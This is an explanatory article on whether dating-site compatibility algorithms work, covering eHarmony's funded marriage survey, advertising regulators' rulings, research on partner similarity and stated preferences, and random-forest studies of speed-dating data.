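A score that explains only a small share of the variance can be useful if a service has many candidates to choose from. Suppose a score accounts for 1% of the differences in later satisfaction, which is a correlation of 0.1. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 candidates will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average score (a standard deviation measures typical spread). The expected gain in satisfaction is a tenth of that, or 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a couple from the middle of the range to about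 the 60th percentile. This would be a real benefit, though far short of finding a soulmate, so the review's argument is stronger against the companies' promises than against matching itself.

Finkel thinks a different kind of service could do better. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Q & A With Eli Finkel*, he proposes that users spend an hour on three-minute webcam dates with 15 people, filling in a one-minute questionnaire after each. Software would analyse their facial expressions, word choice and emotional tone, and the site would follow up later to learn which pairs had done well. Unlike a service that predicts compatibility between strangers, this one would have data on how two people interacted when they met.

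### The 2013 survey of American marriages

In their Scientific American article, the two psychologists predicted that the major sites and their advisers would soon report happier and more stable couples. John Cacioppo, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, and four colleagues published a prominent study of this kind in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2013. They analysed a nationally representative survey of 19,131 people who had married between 2005 and 2012, and reported that more than a third of these marriages had begun online.

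People who had met online did slightly better on both measures. According to The Journalist's Resource's summary of the paper, 5.96% of marriages between people who met online had broken up, compared with 7.67% for those who met offline. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 5.64 for the online group and 5.48 for the offline group. Cacioppo called the effects "quite small" and said they did not hold for everyone. They are far smaller than the gap Carter and Buckwalter found among couples who had volunteered good news about their relationships.

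eHarmony commissioned the survey and paid Harris Interactive $130,000 to conduct it, according to The Durango Herald. Cacioppo had sat on the company's scientific advisory board since 2007, and another author, Gian Gonzaga, had been director of eHarmony Labs. Knight Science Journalism (2013) found the potential conflicts of interest at least as interesting as the results, and remarked that it would be a big surprise to see a study commissioned by eHarmony which found that online couples were more miserable. This is a fair worry about which studies reach publication, even if nobody tampers with the data.

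Before analysing the data, the researchers agreed with eHarmony that the company would not affect publication, according to the University of Chicago's *Meeting online leads to happier, more enduring marriages*. They also followed the procedures of a leading medical journal, including oversight by independent statisticians. Cacioppo defended the funding in Scientific American's *Meeting Your Spouse Online May Lead to A Better Marriage* by saying that governments had paid for very little research on love and marriage.

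A bigger problem is that the main comparison did not test matching. Only about 45% of the people who met online did so through a dating site. The rest met through channels such as social networks, chat rooms, instant messages and online games, where no algorithm had judged them compatible. Dating-site users made up roughly a sixth of the whole sample, and many dating sites simply let users search for partners themselves.

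People who met online also tended to be older, better educated and better paid than those who met offline, and were more likely to have a job. The differences in outcome persisted after the researchers controlled for demographic characteristics, but Cacioppo acknowledged that people who met online might have had different personalities or a stronger wish for a lasting marriage. Online daters could also choose from more people, which may lead to a better choice with or without a compatibility score.

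The survey recorded which site people had used, so it contains some evidence on eHarmony. Britain's advertising regulator, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), reviewed these results in a 2018 ruling. eHarmony couples had the highest average satisfaction of any group, but the result was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. The most favourable finding for the company was that its couples broke up less often than couples from other dating sites, though more often than couples who had met through email, online communities or messages on blogs. The advantage over other dating sites could come from the algorithm, from eHarmony's screening, or from its reputation as a place for people who want to marry.

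### Later comparisons of online and offline couples

More recent studies have generally been less favourable to meeting online. In *Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (2025), Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues surveyed people in 50 countries, 6,646 of whom had a partner. About 16% had met that partner online. Among relationships that began in 2010 or later, average satisfaction was 4.20 out of 5 for people who had met online and 4.28 for those who had met offline. People who had met online also reported slightly less intimacy, passion and commitment.

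The paper describes these differences as small to medium and reports the difference in satisfaction as 0.43 standard deviations, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. A gap of 0.08 points could equal 0.43 standard deviations only if the standard deviation were about 0.19, meaning that nearly everyone gave almost the same answer on a five-point scale. The paper's regression estimate of −0.09 fits the averages much better and suggests a very small difference.

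Kowal and colleagues cite some recent studies that found higher satisfaction among couples who met offline and others that found no reliable difference, including Potarca's *The demography of swiping right*, a 2020 study of couples in Switzerland. One possible reason for the change since 2013 is that quick, photo-based apps have replaced many of the older websites that used long profiles. The people who meet online may also have changed. In the American survey they had higher incomes than other people, but in the 50-country survey they rated their social status lower.

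Neither the small advantage for couples who met online reported in 2013 nor the small disadvantage reported in 2025 shows whether compatibility algorithms work. In the 2025 study, Kowal and colleagues asked only whether people had met online or "in a traditional way", so someone who had replied to a stranger's comment on social media counted the same as someone with a high score on a matching site.

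### How regulators judged the claims

Under advertising law, a regulator only has to decide whether a company can support what it tells customers, not whether its algorithm works. According to Finkel and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have at least the level of evidence that their advertisements claim, and it does not accept customers' testimonials as a substitute. In their 2012 review, they nevertheless judged that regulators had taken a hands-off approach to dating sites. Rival companies were more active in challenging one another's claims, and the advertising industry's own review body upheld several of their complaints.

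Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) ruled against eHarmony twice. The first case, in 2009, concerned a television advertisement's claim that 2% of American newlyweds had met through the service. The Irish Times' *Success of online dating is not 'scientifically proven'* (2018) reports that the ASA found the advertisement misleading because eHarmony had extrapolated the figure from an online survey but presented it as definitive.

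The second case began in July 2017, when an eHarmony poster on the London Underground advertised a "scientifically proven matching system" under the headline "Step aside, fate. It's time science had a go at love". One person complained that nobody could have scientific proof about a dating system. eHarmony replied that "scientific" meant based on the methods or principles of science, and that the poster did not promise lasting love or better results than other dating sites. It said it had built the algorithm on data from more than 50,000 married couples in 23 countries, and it submitted its patent and two published studies.

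The ASA decided that readers would take "scientifically proven" to mean that studies had shown a significantly greater chance of finding lasting love with the service than without it. It checked the two studies against that claim. One was the 2013 survey, with the mixed results for eHarmony described above. The other, judging by the ASA's description, was Carter and Buckwalter's study or one very like it. The ASA objected that the couples in that study had selected themselves after the company offered incentives. Neither study gave the percentage of all eHarmony users who had found lasting love, so neither could show that joining improved anyone's chances. The patent didn't support the claim either, because a patent protects an invention and doesn't measure its results.

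The ASA ruled in 2018 that the claim was misleading and told eHarmony not to repeat it without adequate evidence. Romain Bertrand, eHarmony UK's managing director, said the company "respectfully" disagreed but would make its advertising as clear as possible. The ASA did not find that the algorithm failed, and eHarmony could keep using it.

### Trade secrets and outside tests

When asked for more evidence, the companies usually reply that they cannot publish their methods. Gonzaga, then eHarmony's chief scientist, said that outside inspection would reveal the "secret sauce" to competitors. Carter and Buckwalter write that the algorithms "must remain proprietary". When LA Weekly asked about eHarmony's research, a spokeswoman would say only that the system drew on years of empirical and clinical research on married couples. The newspaper also quoted an advertising lawyer, Stuart Friedel, who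 said that the law does not require companies to publish the studies behind their claims.

Finkel and colleagues accept that companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy, citing the recipe for Coca-Cola, but they object that Coca-Cola rarely appeals to science to sell its drinks. They prefer a comparison with medicines, whose makers must give a regulator detailed information before testing a product on people. The Association for Psychological Science's *Grading The Online Dating Industry* reports that the psychologist Arthur Aron, in a preface to the review, proposed a panel to grade the scientific credibility of each dating site.

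A matchmaking company could reasonably keep its formula secret and still let others test its predictions. It could give independent statisticians a list of anonymous pairs with their scores and relationship outcomes. Competitors would learn whether the score worked without learning how to calculate it.

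## Do shared traits or stated preferences show who will suit whom?

Most matching questionnaires assume either that similar people suit each other or that people can say in advance what kind of partner they will like. Researchers can test both assumptions without knowing any company's formula.

The premise about similarity combines three claims: that partners resemble each other, that people are attracted to others like themselves, and that couples are happier when the partners are alike. Each claim needs its own evidence, because partners could resemble each other even if similarity had no effect on attraction or happiness.

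### How alike partners are

Tanya Horwitz and colleagues combined 480 correlations between partners from 199 earlier studies, covering 22 traits. They then calculated correlations for 133 traits using data on up to 79,074 couples in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *News flash opposites don't actually attract* (2023), partners tended to be alike on 82% to 89% of the traits. The strength of this pattern, called assortative mating, varied widely from trait to trait.

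| Characteristic | Correlation between partners | Chance that a person in the upper half has a partner in the upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 0.87 | 84% |
| Political values | 0.58 | 70% |
| Extraversion | 0.08 | 53% |
| Being a morning or evening person | −0.18 | 44% |

The percentages are calculated from the correlations, assuming the values follow a bell curve. With no resemblance, the chance would be 50%, so knowing that one partner is outgoing barely helps predict whether the other is. Education and religious attitudes also had high correlations, while personality, the usual basis for matching, had some of the lowest.

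Partners may be alike because they chose each other for a shared trait, grew more similar while living together, or met because they already lived in similar circumstances. Sjaarda and Kutalik (2023), in *Partner choice, confounding and trait convergence all contribute to phenotypic partner similarity*, tried to separate these explanations for 118 traits in 51,664 couples. They used genetic variants, which living together cannot change, as stand-ins for the traits. They found evidence of partner choice for 64 traits, but for 40 of those, partners were more alike than choice alone would explain. Household income accounted for about 30% of the correlations between partners, and education for about 12%.

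*Non-random mating patterns within and across education and mental and somatic health* addressed a similar question using the medical records of 187,926 Norwegian first-time parents. Five to ten years before the birth, the typical correlation between the two parents' mental health conditions was 0.14. In established couples it was 0.25, which suggests that partners' mental health becomes more alike over time. Adjusting for school grades or education reduced the correlations in health by 30% to 40%. People may therefore pair up by education and end up with a partner of similar health without looking for one.

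*Parental haplotype reconstruction in up to 440,209 UK and Estonian individuals* found a correlation of 0.50 between British partners' vitamin D levels, but no genetic sign that people had paired up by vitamin D level. Partners probably end up with similar levels because they share meals and holidays.

In research described by the University of Cologne, Thomas Leopold followed 1,180 German couples for up to 16 years from the start of their life together. Partners' personalities were already somewhat alike at the beginning, and Leopold attributes the resemblance mainly to partner choice.

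### Why resemblance doesn't justify matching strangers

Even when partners do choose each other, they may end up alike without wanting someone similar. Imagine 100 men and 100 women who all agree on how attractive each person is, and who all want the most attractive partner they can get. The most attractive man and woman choose each other, then the next two do, and so on down the list. The couples would match perfectly on attractiveness although nobody preferred a similar partner. Because even the people at the bottom of the list would have liked those at the top as much as everyone else did, the social relations model would attribute these couples entirely to partner effects, leaving no relationship effects for a matchmaker to find.

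Surveys of couples have the selection problem too, since they leave out pairs who met but never became couples. Some sorting also happens before the service matches anyone. If its members are mostly graduates in their thirties living in one city, two members chosen at random will already be alike in several of the ways couples usually are.

### Attraction to similar people

In the classic experiments on similarity and attraction, participants judged strangers without meeting them, by reading questionnaires the strangers had supposedly filled in. The researchers had written the answers to agree or disagree with the participant's own. Participants liked the strangers who agreed with them much more.

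A 2008 meta-analysis of 313 studies, by Montoya, Horton and Kirchner, found that actual similarity was less closely linked to attraction when people knew each other better. Tidwell, Eastwick and Finkel (2013) report its main results in *Perceived, not actual, similarity predicts initial attraction in a live romantic context*. The correlation between actual similarity and attraction was 0.59 when people had not interacted, 0.21 after a short interaction, and 0.08 in existing relationships, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Perceived similarity, meaning how similar people thought they were, had a correlation of 0.39 with attraction, regardless of how much they had interacted.

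An invented stranger's questionnaire is like a dating profile in that the reader knows nothing else about the person. Similarity could therefore help predict who replies to whom, even if it does little to predict how the date goes. But few of the 313 studies involved people meeting a possible romantic partner for the first time, and some of the "short interactions" were with job candidates or friends.

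Tidwell and colleagues ran a speed-dating study of 187 undergraduates, whose average age was 19.6. The students described themselves in an online questionnaire about 11 days before the event, then had four-minute dates with 11 or 12 people of the opposite sex. After each date, they rated how much they liked the other person. The researchers compared each pair on 26 measures, including personality, political views, religion, interests and academic subject.

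Actual similarity predicted almost nothing about how much students liked each other. On average, a pair who were one standard deviation more alike than usual liked each other only 0.005 standard deviations more. Only three of the 26 measures had a statistically significant effect. Similarity in attitudes to casual sex raised liking by 0.08 standard deviations, while students slightly preferred people who differed from them in friendliness and dependability. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the social relations model, the average effect rose to 0.02, which was statistically significant but still tiny.

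However, when the students said after each date whether the two of them seemed to have a lot in common and similar personalities, their answers predicted liking very strongly, at 0.75. But when the researchers calculated perceived similarity trait by trait, from each student's ratings of themselves and of the date, the figure was only 0.05. Saying that they had a lot in common may have been largely another way for students to say that the date went well. In any case, a matchmaker couldn't measure this impression in advance.

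Tidwell and colleagues also show how easily similarity can falsely appear to predict liking. In their study, similarity in attractiveness seemed to predict liking until they adjusted for how each person had rated themselves. To see why, suppose most students rate their own looks at about 7 out of 9. A date who rates an 8 is one point away from them, and a date who rates a 4 is three points away. The more attractive date will therefore count as more similar to most students, and will also be more popular. A company that compared its similarity scores with users' ratings of their dates could easily make this mistake.

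### Satisfaction in similar couples

The same problem affects research on married couples. Two agreeable people will probably get on well, but two disagreeable people, who are just as similar to each other, may argue often. A study has to account for each partner's own traits before it can attribute any of the couple's happiness to similarity.

Dyrenforth, Kashy and colleagues (2010), in *Predicting relationship and life satisfaction from personality in nationally representative samples*, used surveys of 5,278 married people in Australia, 6,554 in the United Kingdom and 11,418 in Germany, a total of 11,625 couples according to The Day's *Similarity overrated for match-ups*. The researchers measured the Big Five personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience.

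| Source of the difference | Share of the variance in relationship satisfaction |
|---|---|
| A person's own personality | About 6% |
| The partner's personality | 1% to 3% |
| Similarity between the two | Less than 0.5% |

Finkel's 2012 review gave a similar figure for personality matching. Even 0.5% of the variance corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.07. Agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable people made better partners in general.

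Some smaller studies have had more encouraging results. *Couple similarity and marital satisfaction* (2006) found that, among 248 married couples, those who were more similar were more satisfied and had fewer negative feelings. The link was stronger for values and for personality traits related to gender roles than for attitudes or religiosity, where the results were weak and inconsistent. Partners resemble each other most in their beliefs, so these results slightly undercut the idea of matching people on beliefs.

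*Longitudinal Actor, Partner, and Similarity Effects of Personality on Well-Being* found that, in 4,464 couples, personality similarity explained little about well-being compared with the partners' individual traits, even with a more flexible method than usual. The usual method subtracts one partner's score from the other's, which treats two very anxious people and two very calm people as equally well matched. The paper instead used response surface analysis, which estimates well-being for every combination of the two partners' trait levels.

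Recent research has mostly confirmed this ranking. Su, Fang and Hou (2026), in *Hearts correspond, love follows*, studied 638 Chinese couples and looked beyond personality to how partners interacted and their family backgrounds. Real couples were more alike than random pairs, especially in family background. Similarity had some effect on marital satisfaction, and that effect varied by gender and stage of marriage, but people's own characteristics remained the strongest predictor.

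The broadest recent survey of the field is a review of 339 articles published between 1937 and 2024, described in PsyPost's *Similarity in long-term romantic couples probably matters less than we think*. The reviewers found no clear evidence that actual similarity strongly or universally influences how couples fare, and they found more support for perceived similarity. They also warned that many of the studies that found no effect were too small to detect any but fairly large ones. Similarity on some traits may therefore have small benefits, though the national surveys make this unlikely for personality.

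### Removing the traits that everyone wants

A service that asks users what they want, as OkCupid did, can work even if similarity doesn't matter, but only if people's stated preferences predict whom they will like. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated from 1 to 11 how desirable 35 traits were in an ideal partner. They then rated their current partner on the same traits or, if they were single, the person they knew whom they most wanted a relationship with. They also answered six questions about their feelings for that person.

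The obvious measure of a match, the correlation between someone's 35 ideals and their partner's 35 traits, is misleading, as an invented example with four traits shows. In the example, Grace has rated her ideal partner and her boyfriend, Tom, on each trait.

| Trait | Average person's ideal | Grace's ideal | Average partner | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Funny | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
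| Sporty | 6 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Religious | 5 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

The correlation between Grace's ideals and Tom's traits is 0.63, so Tom looks like a good match, but he would match most people's ideals on loyalty and humor because nearly everyone wants a loyal and funny partner. To find out whether he suits Grace in particular, the researchers subtract the average for each trait from each rating. Grace's ideals become 0, 0, +2 and −2, and Tom's traits become +1, +1, −1 and +1. The correlation is now −0.82, because Grace wants someone sportier and less religious than most people do, and Tom is less sporty and more religious than most partners.

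In the real data, the uncorrected match predicted people's feelings for their partner or the person they desired with a coefficient of 0.37. After the correction, the coefficient fell to 0.19, so the share of variance explained dropped from roughly 14% to under 4%. The researchers then added a separate measure of how closely the partner or desired person fitted the average ideal of all participants. The coefficient for the individual match fell to 0.11, while the one for the average ideal was 0.34. Having the traits people generally want therefore mattered about three times as much as having the ones the participant particularly wanted.

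Eastwick and colleagues estimate that matching on all 35 traits might explain 2% to 4% of the variance in relationship effects. The share may be lower for a dating service, because the participants rated the partners' traits themselves, and someone in love may describe their partner as having whatever qualities they value. A service would have to rely on what the other person says about themselves, which the researchers expect to produce a smaller effect. For planning future studies, they suggest a cautious figure of 0.10.

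Preferences for single traits predicted ratings less well than preferences across the whole set. The researchers tested whether a trait mattered more to people who said they wanted it. On average, a partner who was one standard deviation higher on a trait received a rating 0.27 standard deviations higher. The increase was about 0.31 among people whose desire for the trait was one standard deviation above average, and about 0.23 among those one standard deviation below. A study would need 4,475 participants to detect an effect this small reliably. For warmth and attractiveness, which almost everyone wants, the difference was close to zero.

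Religion had the largest effect. On average, whether a partner was religious made little difference to how participants felt about them, but participants who wanted a religious partner more than most did felt more positively about religious partners. Extraversion had a similar but smaller effect. Matching questions are therefore useful when they cover traits that some people want and others don't, and of almost no use when they cover a trait like kindness, which nearly everyone wants.

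People were also unreliable judges of how much each trait mattered to them. "A good lover" came 12th among their stated preferences but first in how strongly it predicted their feelings, and "smells good" rose from 15th to fourth. Patience fell from 10th to 18th. Women said they cared more than men did about a partner's earning potential, but it predicted women's and men's feelings almost equally (0.28 and 0.27). Eastwick, Luchies and colleagues had also found in a 2014 meta-analysis that such gender differences in stated preferences did not carry over to people's feelings about actual partners. Some of the changes in rank may have occurred because people who are happy with a partner are probably more inclined to call that partner a good lover. Still, a formula like OkCupid's, which gives some questions 250 times the weight of others because users call them mandatory, depends heavily on users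 knowing what matters to them.

### Ideals stated in advance

Data from the 43-country study did not support the view that ideals influence established relationships more than first attraction. The corrected match had a coefficient of 0.17 for people in relationships and 0.19 for single people. Many researchers, including some who later led the study, had held that view after the 2014 meta-analysis.

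However, these participants had described their ideals and a particular person in the same sitting, whereas dating services collect preferences before introducing people. A second sample of 1,585 Americans came closer to this order. They described their ideals in one survey and, about three and a half months later, rated a current partner or the person they most desired.

| | In the same relationship at both surveys | Single at first, then in a new relationship | Single at both surveys |
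|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 709 | 189 | 687 |
| Uncorrected match | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Corrected match | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The middle column is the best evidence for asking people what they want. These 189 people stated their ideals while single, so they could not have adjusted them to fit the new partner, and how well the partner matched those ideals still predicted how they felt. But they might have adjusted their view of the partner to fit their ideals. They had also chosen the partner themselves, so the study doesn't show how they would have felt about someone a service had picked to match their ideals.

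Among people who stayed single, the ideals they had stated earlier did not predict how they felt about the person they most desired. Eastwick and colleagues call this result "curious" and offer two possible explanations. People who had been rejected in the meantime may have changed their ideals, or single people may see a desired person as matching their ideals only when a survey has just reminded them of those ideals. Either would be a problem for a service that stores a user's preferences and applies them months later. The researchers note that most speed-dating studies also leave several days between asking about ideals and the dates, and studies of first attraction have commonly found no effect of matching.

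### Evidence that people get what they ask for

Other researchers have found more support for stated preferences by looking at the partners people end up with. Campbell, Chin and Stanton found initial evidence in 2016 that people form new relationships with partners who are closer to their ideals. In 2019, Gerlach and colleagues published a further analysis of the 763 German singles they had followed for five months. Both studies measured ideals before the relationship began, which avoids the most obvious objection to surveys of existing couples, that people may adjust their ideals to fit the partner they already have.

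In the 43-country study, too, people who wanted a trait more than others did tended to have, or to desire, a partner with more of it. The average correlation was 0.33, and for religion it was 0.57. Eastwick and colleagues regard such correlations, including those in Gerlach's work, as weak evidence for matching because they have many possible explanations. For example, someone who wants a religious partner probably belongs to a religious community and meets mostly religious people, so they could end up with a religious partner without turning anyone down.

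This objection is convincing if the aim is to predict how much two people will like each other. It matters less for predicting what kind of person someone will settle down with, since it then makes little difference whether preference or opportunity leads them to that partner. A questionnaire may be better for describing a user's likely partner in general terms than for picking that partner out from the many people who fit the description.

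### The case for filters

The strongest effects in this research concern religion, politics, age and education more than personality. Questionnaires may therefore have a modest use in ruling out people whose circumstances or plans conflict with the user's, without predicting which of the others will suit the user best.

The evidence is strongest for religion. Among the 189 Americans in new relationships, those who had wanted a religious partner while single responded much more favourably to a partner's religiousness than the others did, with a coefficient of 0.37, the largest for any single trait. On politics, PsyPost's *New study finds political differences predict lower relationship quality* describes an analysis of 11 datasets from 2020 to 2022, with more than 4,000 participants and more than 500 couples.

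Whether two people want children and how far apart they live matter for more practical reasons. If one person is set on having children and the other is determined not to, one of them will have to give up something important or the relationship will probably end, however much they like each other. Two people who live 500 miles apart may never go on a first date.

Studies of students are poorly suited to testing any of this. If an age gap causes trouble only when it exceeds ten years, age would appear not to matter among undergraduates of about 19 or 20, because hardly any pair would have such a gap. The students in Tidwell's study also attended the same university, so they had similar educations and lived within reach of each other, and few were likely to be planning a family soon. Even so, in the analysis with the social relations model, similarity in academic subject, interests, religion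 and home state had an average effect of 0.05, compared with 0.004 for the 14 personal qualities such as ambition and confidence. The 43-country study covered a much wider range of ages, but its participants had to choose people of about their own age whom they had already met, so the pairs had in effect been filtered by age and distance before the study began.

Filters can greatly reduce the number of possible partners, though. If 1,000 single people live nearby and each of four independent filters removes half of them, only about 60 remain. Some of those removed might have been good partners, particularly if users set limits they don't keep to in practice, like the Tinder user who asked for people under 27 but kept approving people in their thirties. Much of the evidence for filters is also just evidence that partners resemble each other, so it has all the weaknesses described above. No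 experiment in this research introduced strangers at random across religions or age groups to see how they got on.

Filters can also make a compatibility score look better than it is. If a company compares pairs of all ages, religions and locations, the whole advantage of the high-scoring pairs could come from three or four basic questions, with the other hundred adding nothing. A fairer test would include only pairs that have already passed the filters.

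## Can machine learning predict attraction before two people meet?

Similarity and stated preferences are only two of the ways two people's traits might combine. Anxious people might get on best with calm ones, or people with low self-esteem might be especially drawn to extraverts. Researchers who test such ideas one at a time will miss any combination they don't think of. Machine learning can check thousands of combinations by searching data for patterns that nobody specified in advance.

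Joel and colleagues tested this in 2017 with data from two groups of speed-daters at Northwestern University, 163 students in 2005 and 187 in 2007. One to two weeks before the dates, the students completed a half-hour online questionnaire. It included 182 measures for the first group and 112 for the second, including personality, well-being, values, attitudes to casual sex, how attractive the students thought they were, and what they wanted in a partner. These were mostly standard measures, which other publications had cited 96,236 times in total.

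Each student then had about 12 four-minute dates, for a total of 958 pairs in the first group and 1,092 in the second. After each date, each person rated how much they liked the other, how sexually attracted they were to them, and how likely they were to say yes to them. The researchers averaged the three answers and split the result into actor, partner and relationship effects.

### How a random forest looks for matches

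The researchers used random forests, which combine thousands of decision trees. Each tree sorts pairs into groups. It might first split them by whether the woman is very extraverted, then split the pairs with a very extraverted woman by whether the man has low self-esteem. The prediction for each pair is its group's average. To build the tree, the computer tries every available measure and cut-off, keeps the split that most improves the predictions, and repeats the process within each group.

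A single tree tends to fit chance patterns. The trees in a forest use different parts of the data and different measures, so a chance pattern that appears in only a few of them has little effect on the average prediction.

The method can find unexpected combinations of traits because the second test in a decision tree can depend on the result of the first. It could detect, for example, that a woman's extraversion matters more to men with low self-esteem, even if nobody had suggested it. In ordinary regression, the researchers would have to enter that combination themselves. With 181 measures for each person in the first group, there were 32,761 possible pairings of a man's measure with a woman's.

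Relationship effects are still a difficult target for decision trees. Suppose quiet people especially like quiet people, and outgoing people especially like outgoing people, with these relationship effects:

| | Quiet woman | Outgoing woman |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet man | +1 | −1 |
| Outgoing man | −1 | +1 |

If a tree splits the pairs by the man's personality alone, or by the woman's alone, both groups average zero. The pattern appears only after both splits, but a tree is built one split at a time, and the first split does not improve its predictions. Relationship effects generally have this form because the calculation removes each person's average. A forest can still find the pattern, since some trees will make the first split by chance, but it may miss a weak one.

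### Popularity was predictable, compatibility was not

The random forests predicted some of the differences in how much students liked others and how much others liked them. They predicted essentially none of the differences in who especially liked whom, although these relationship effects were the largest of the three components, at about a third of the variance in desire.

| Predicted effect | Variance explained within each group | Correlation when the 2005 model predicted 2007 results | Chance that someone predicted to be above average was |
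|---|---|---|---|
| Actor effect | 5% to 18% | 0.19 | 56% |
| Partner effect | 18% to 27% | 0.26 | 58% |
| Men's relationship effects | −4.6% to −0.2% | −0.06 | 48% |
| Women's relationship effects | −2.7% to 1.3% | 0.02 | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the correlations, assuming the values follow a bell curve. The paper's abstract gives wider ranges, 4% to 18% for actor effects and 7% to 27% for partner effects. The lower figures apparently come from the test on the 2007 students, because correlations of 0.19 and 0.26 correspond to about 4% and 7% of the variance.

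The only positive result for relationship effects, 1.3%, came from a model that used three measures to predict the 2005 women's desire. When the researchers applied the same strict selection to the 2007 women, no measures passed. The measures selected also differed from one relationship model to another, which is typical of chance findings.

The successful predictions were fairly unsurprising. Students who considered themselves attractive and desirable were more popular with their dates. Those who expected to be choosy tended to be somewhat choosier, and those who wanted a warm, responsive date tended to like more people. A dating service could use such answers to estimate who will be popular, but it would recommend the same people to everyone.

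Joel had expected to predict at least some of the relationship effects. "I didn't expect we would find zero," she said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Romantic Matches Are Hard to Predict Before People Meet*.

### Could the method have missed compatibility?

When the data also included students' ratings after each date, such as how much chemistry they had felt, the random forests explained 16% to 29% of the variance in relationship effects. Relationship effects were therefore not just random noise, and the method could predict some of their variance.

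Predicting desire from these ratings was much easier, however. A student's rating of the chemistry with a particular date already concerns that pair, so a tree can use it in a single split without combining two people's traits. The rating may also be little more than another measure of desire. In *How Do People Feel About Mates?*, a review of research on how people evaluate partners, Eastwick and Joel (2025) warn that people's answers to many questions about a relationship mostly reflect one overall feeling. They describe a questionnaire of deliberately meaningless statements, such as "The daffodil in my relationship is close to ideal". People who agreed more with these statements were also more satisfied and committed.

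The 2017 paper's simulations are more relevant. Joel and colleagues generated artificial speed-dating data in which desire depended partly on how one person's preferences combined with the other's traits. Random forests found these combinations about as accurately as a regression that was given the relevant combinations in advance, and they still did well after the researchers added irrelevant measures. So random forests can detect matching effects of a reasonable size, but the simulations don't show that they would detect hundreds of very weak effects in about 1,000 pairs.

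### Seven months of romantic interests

Students who have known someone for weeks have had more time than speed-daters to notice whether they suit each other. In *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*, Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2022) followed 208 single first-year students for seven months. The students first completed 159 measures about themselves. Every three weeks, they named the two people they most wanted a relationship with and kept rating everyone they had named before. They named 1,065 potential partners, about five each on average.

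When students first named someone, they also completed 30 measures about that person, such as how attractive and supportive the person seemed and whether the interest seemed mutual. The researchers compared random forests that used only the students' own traits, only their views of the potential partner, or both. If certain types of people respond especially well to certain qualities, the forests that used both should predict interest better than those that used only the students' views.

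The students' own traits explained about 7% of the variance in their initial and peak romantic interest, and their views of the potential partner explained about 31%. Using both explained about 3 percentage points more than the views alone, but none of the 16 statistical comparisons showed a significant improvement. Some of those 3 points could also come from some students being more easily interested in anyone, rather than from matching.

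Eastwick and his coauthors also tested whether students were more interested in people who matched their stated ideals on 14 traits. After they corrected for what everyone wants, the coefficient for matching was −0.03, and no single trait showed a significant matching effect. This is much closer to the 43-country study's figure for Americans who stayed single (0.01) than to its overall figure (0.19).

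Predicting later interest was even harder. Students' average interest in a potential partner fell by nearly one point on a seven-point scale within three weeks of first naming that person, and only 11% of the potential partners ever became dating partners. No random forest explained more than 10% of the variance in the students' final ratings, and none could usefully predict whose interest would rise or fall. These models had an advantage over a matchmaker, because the students had already met the people they were rating.

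In other respects, the study was a weaker test of matchmaking than speed-dating was. Unlike the users of a dating service, the potential partners did not fill in questionnaires, so the forests could combine a student's traits only with that student's impression of the other person. The students also chose whom to rate, which left out everyone who had never interested them.

This selection may explain why outside judges' ratings of the potential partners' photographs had almost no connection with how interested the students were. In an article by Nikos-Rose for the University of California, Eastwick takes the weak connection to mean that young people are looking for compatibility rather than competing for the most valuable partner. But if students mostly name people they already find attractive enough, differences in looks will matter less among those people than in a room full of strangers.

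### What a first impression predicts

The failure to predict relationship effects after a four-minute date would matter little if those effects were only a passing mood. In *Initial impressions of compatibility and mate value predict later dating and romantic interest*, Baxter, Maxwell and colleagues (2022) tested whether they have lasting importance. They combined three speed-dating studies with 559 participants and more than 6,600 dates. Two were the Northwestern studies, plus an event for men who date men. The third took place at a comic book convention in Toronto. Participants whose interest was mutual answered follow-up surveys for one to four months.

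The table shows how strongly three parts of the first impression predicted what happened later, in odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no connection, and a higher ratio means the outcome was more likely.

| Later outcome | The date was popular with everyone | The participant especially liked the date | The date especially liked the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant made first contact | 1.92 | 1.56 | 1.08 |
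| The two met or corresponded | 1.15 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| The participant was romantically interested | 2.45 | 1.75 | 1.24 |

Popularity better predicted who received a first message, but compatibility better predicted whether two people met or stayed in touch. Whether the special liking was mutual also mattered. All these effects were modest. Across the outcomes, the average correlation was 0.22 for the date's popularity and 0.15 for the participant's special liking, or about 5% and 2% of the variance.

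Four minutes together therefore gave some information about compatibility that more than 100 questionnaire measures had not. This supports Finkel's proposal for short webcam dates more than it supports matching strangers. The follow-ups included only pairs in which both people had said yes, so they don't show what would have happened between people who rejected each other.

### Students, brain scans and four-minute dates

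These studies are not fully independent because some of them share participants. The 187 students from 2007 also took part in Tidwell and colleagues' research on similarity, and Baxter's team reused both Northwestern samples. An unusual feature of those students or events could have affected several of the results.

The students were also very similar in age and education, and Joel and colleagues acknowledge that relationship effects might be predictable in a more varied group. The result of zero is therefore most relevant after a dating service has filtered people by age and background, which is when a personality questionnaire is supposed to help.

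Self-reports are also limited because people may not know or admit the things about themselves that determine whom they will like. Kajimura, Ito and Izuma (2021), in *Brain Knows Who Is on the Same Wavelength*, used brain scans instead. According to a seminar summary from the Japanese research centre CiNet (2021), participants were scanned at rest and several days later had three-minute dates with people of the opposite sex. An algorithm then predicted which pairs were compatible. Kyoto Institute of Technology (2021), where Kajimura worked, reported that similarity between two people's brain connectivity patterns partly predicted compatibility when questionnaires did not.

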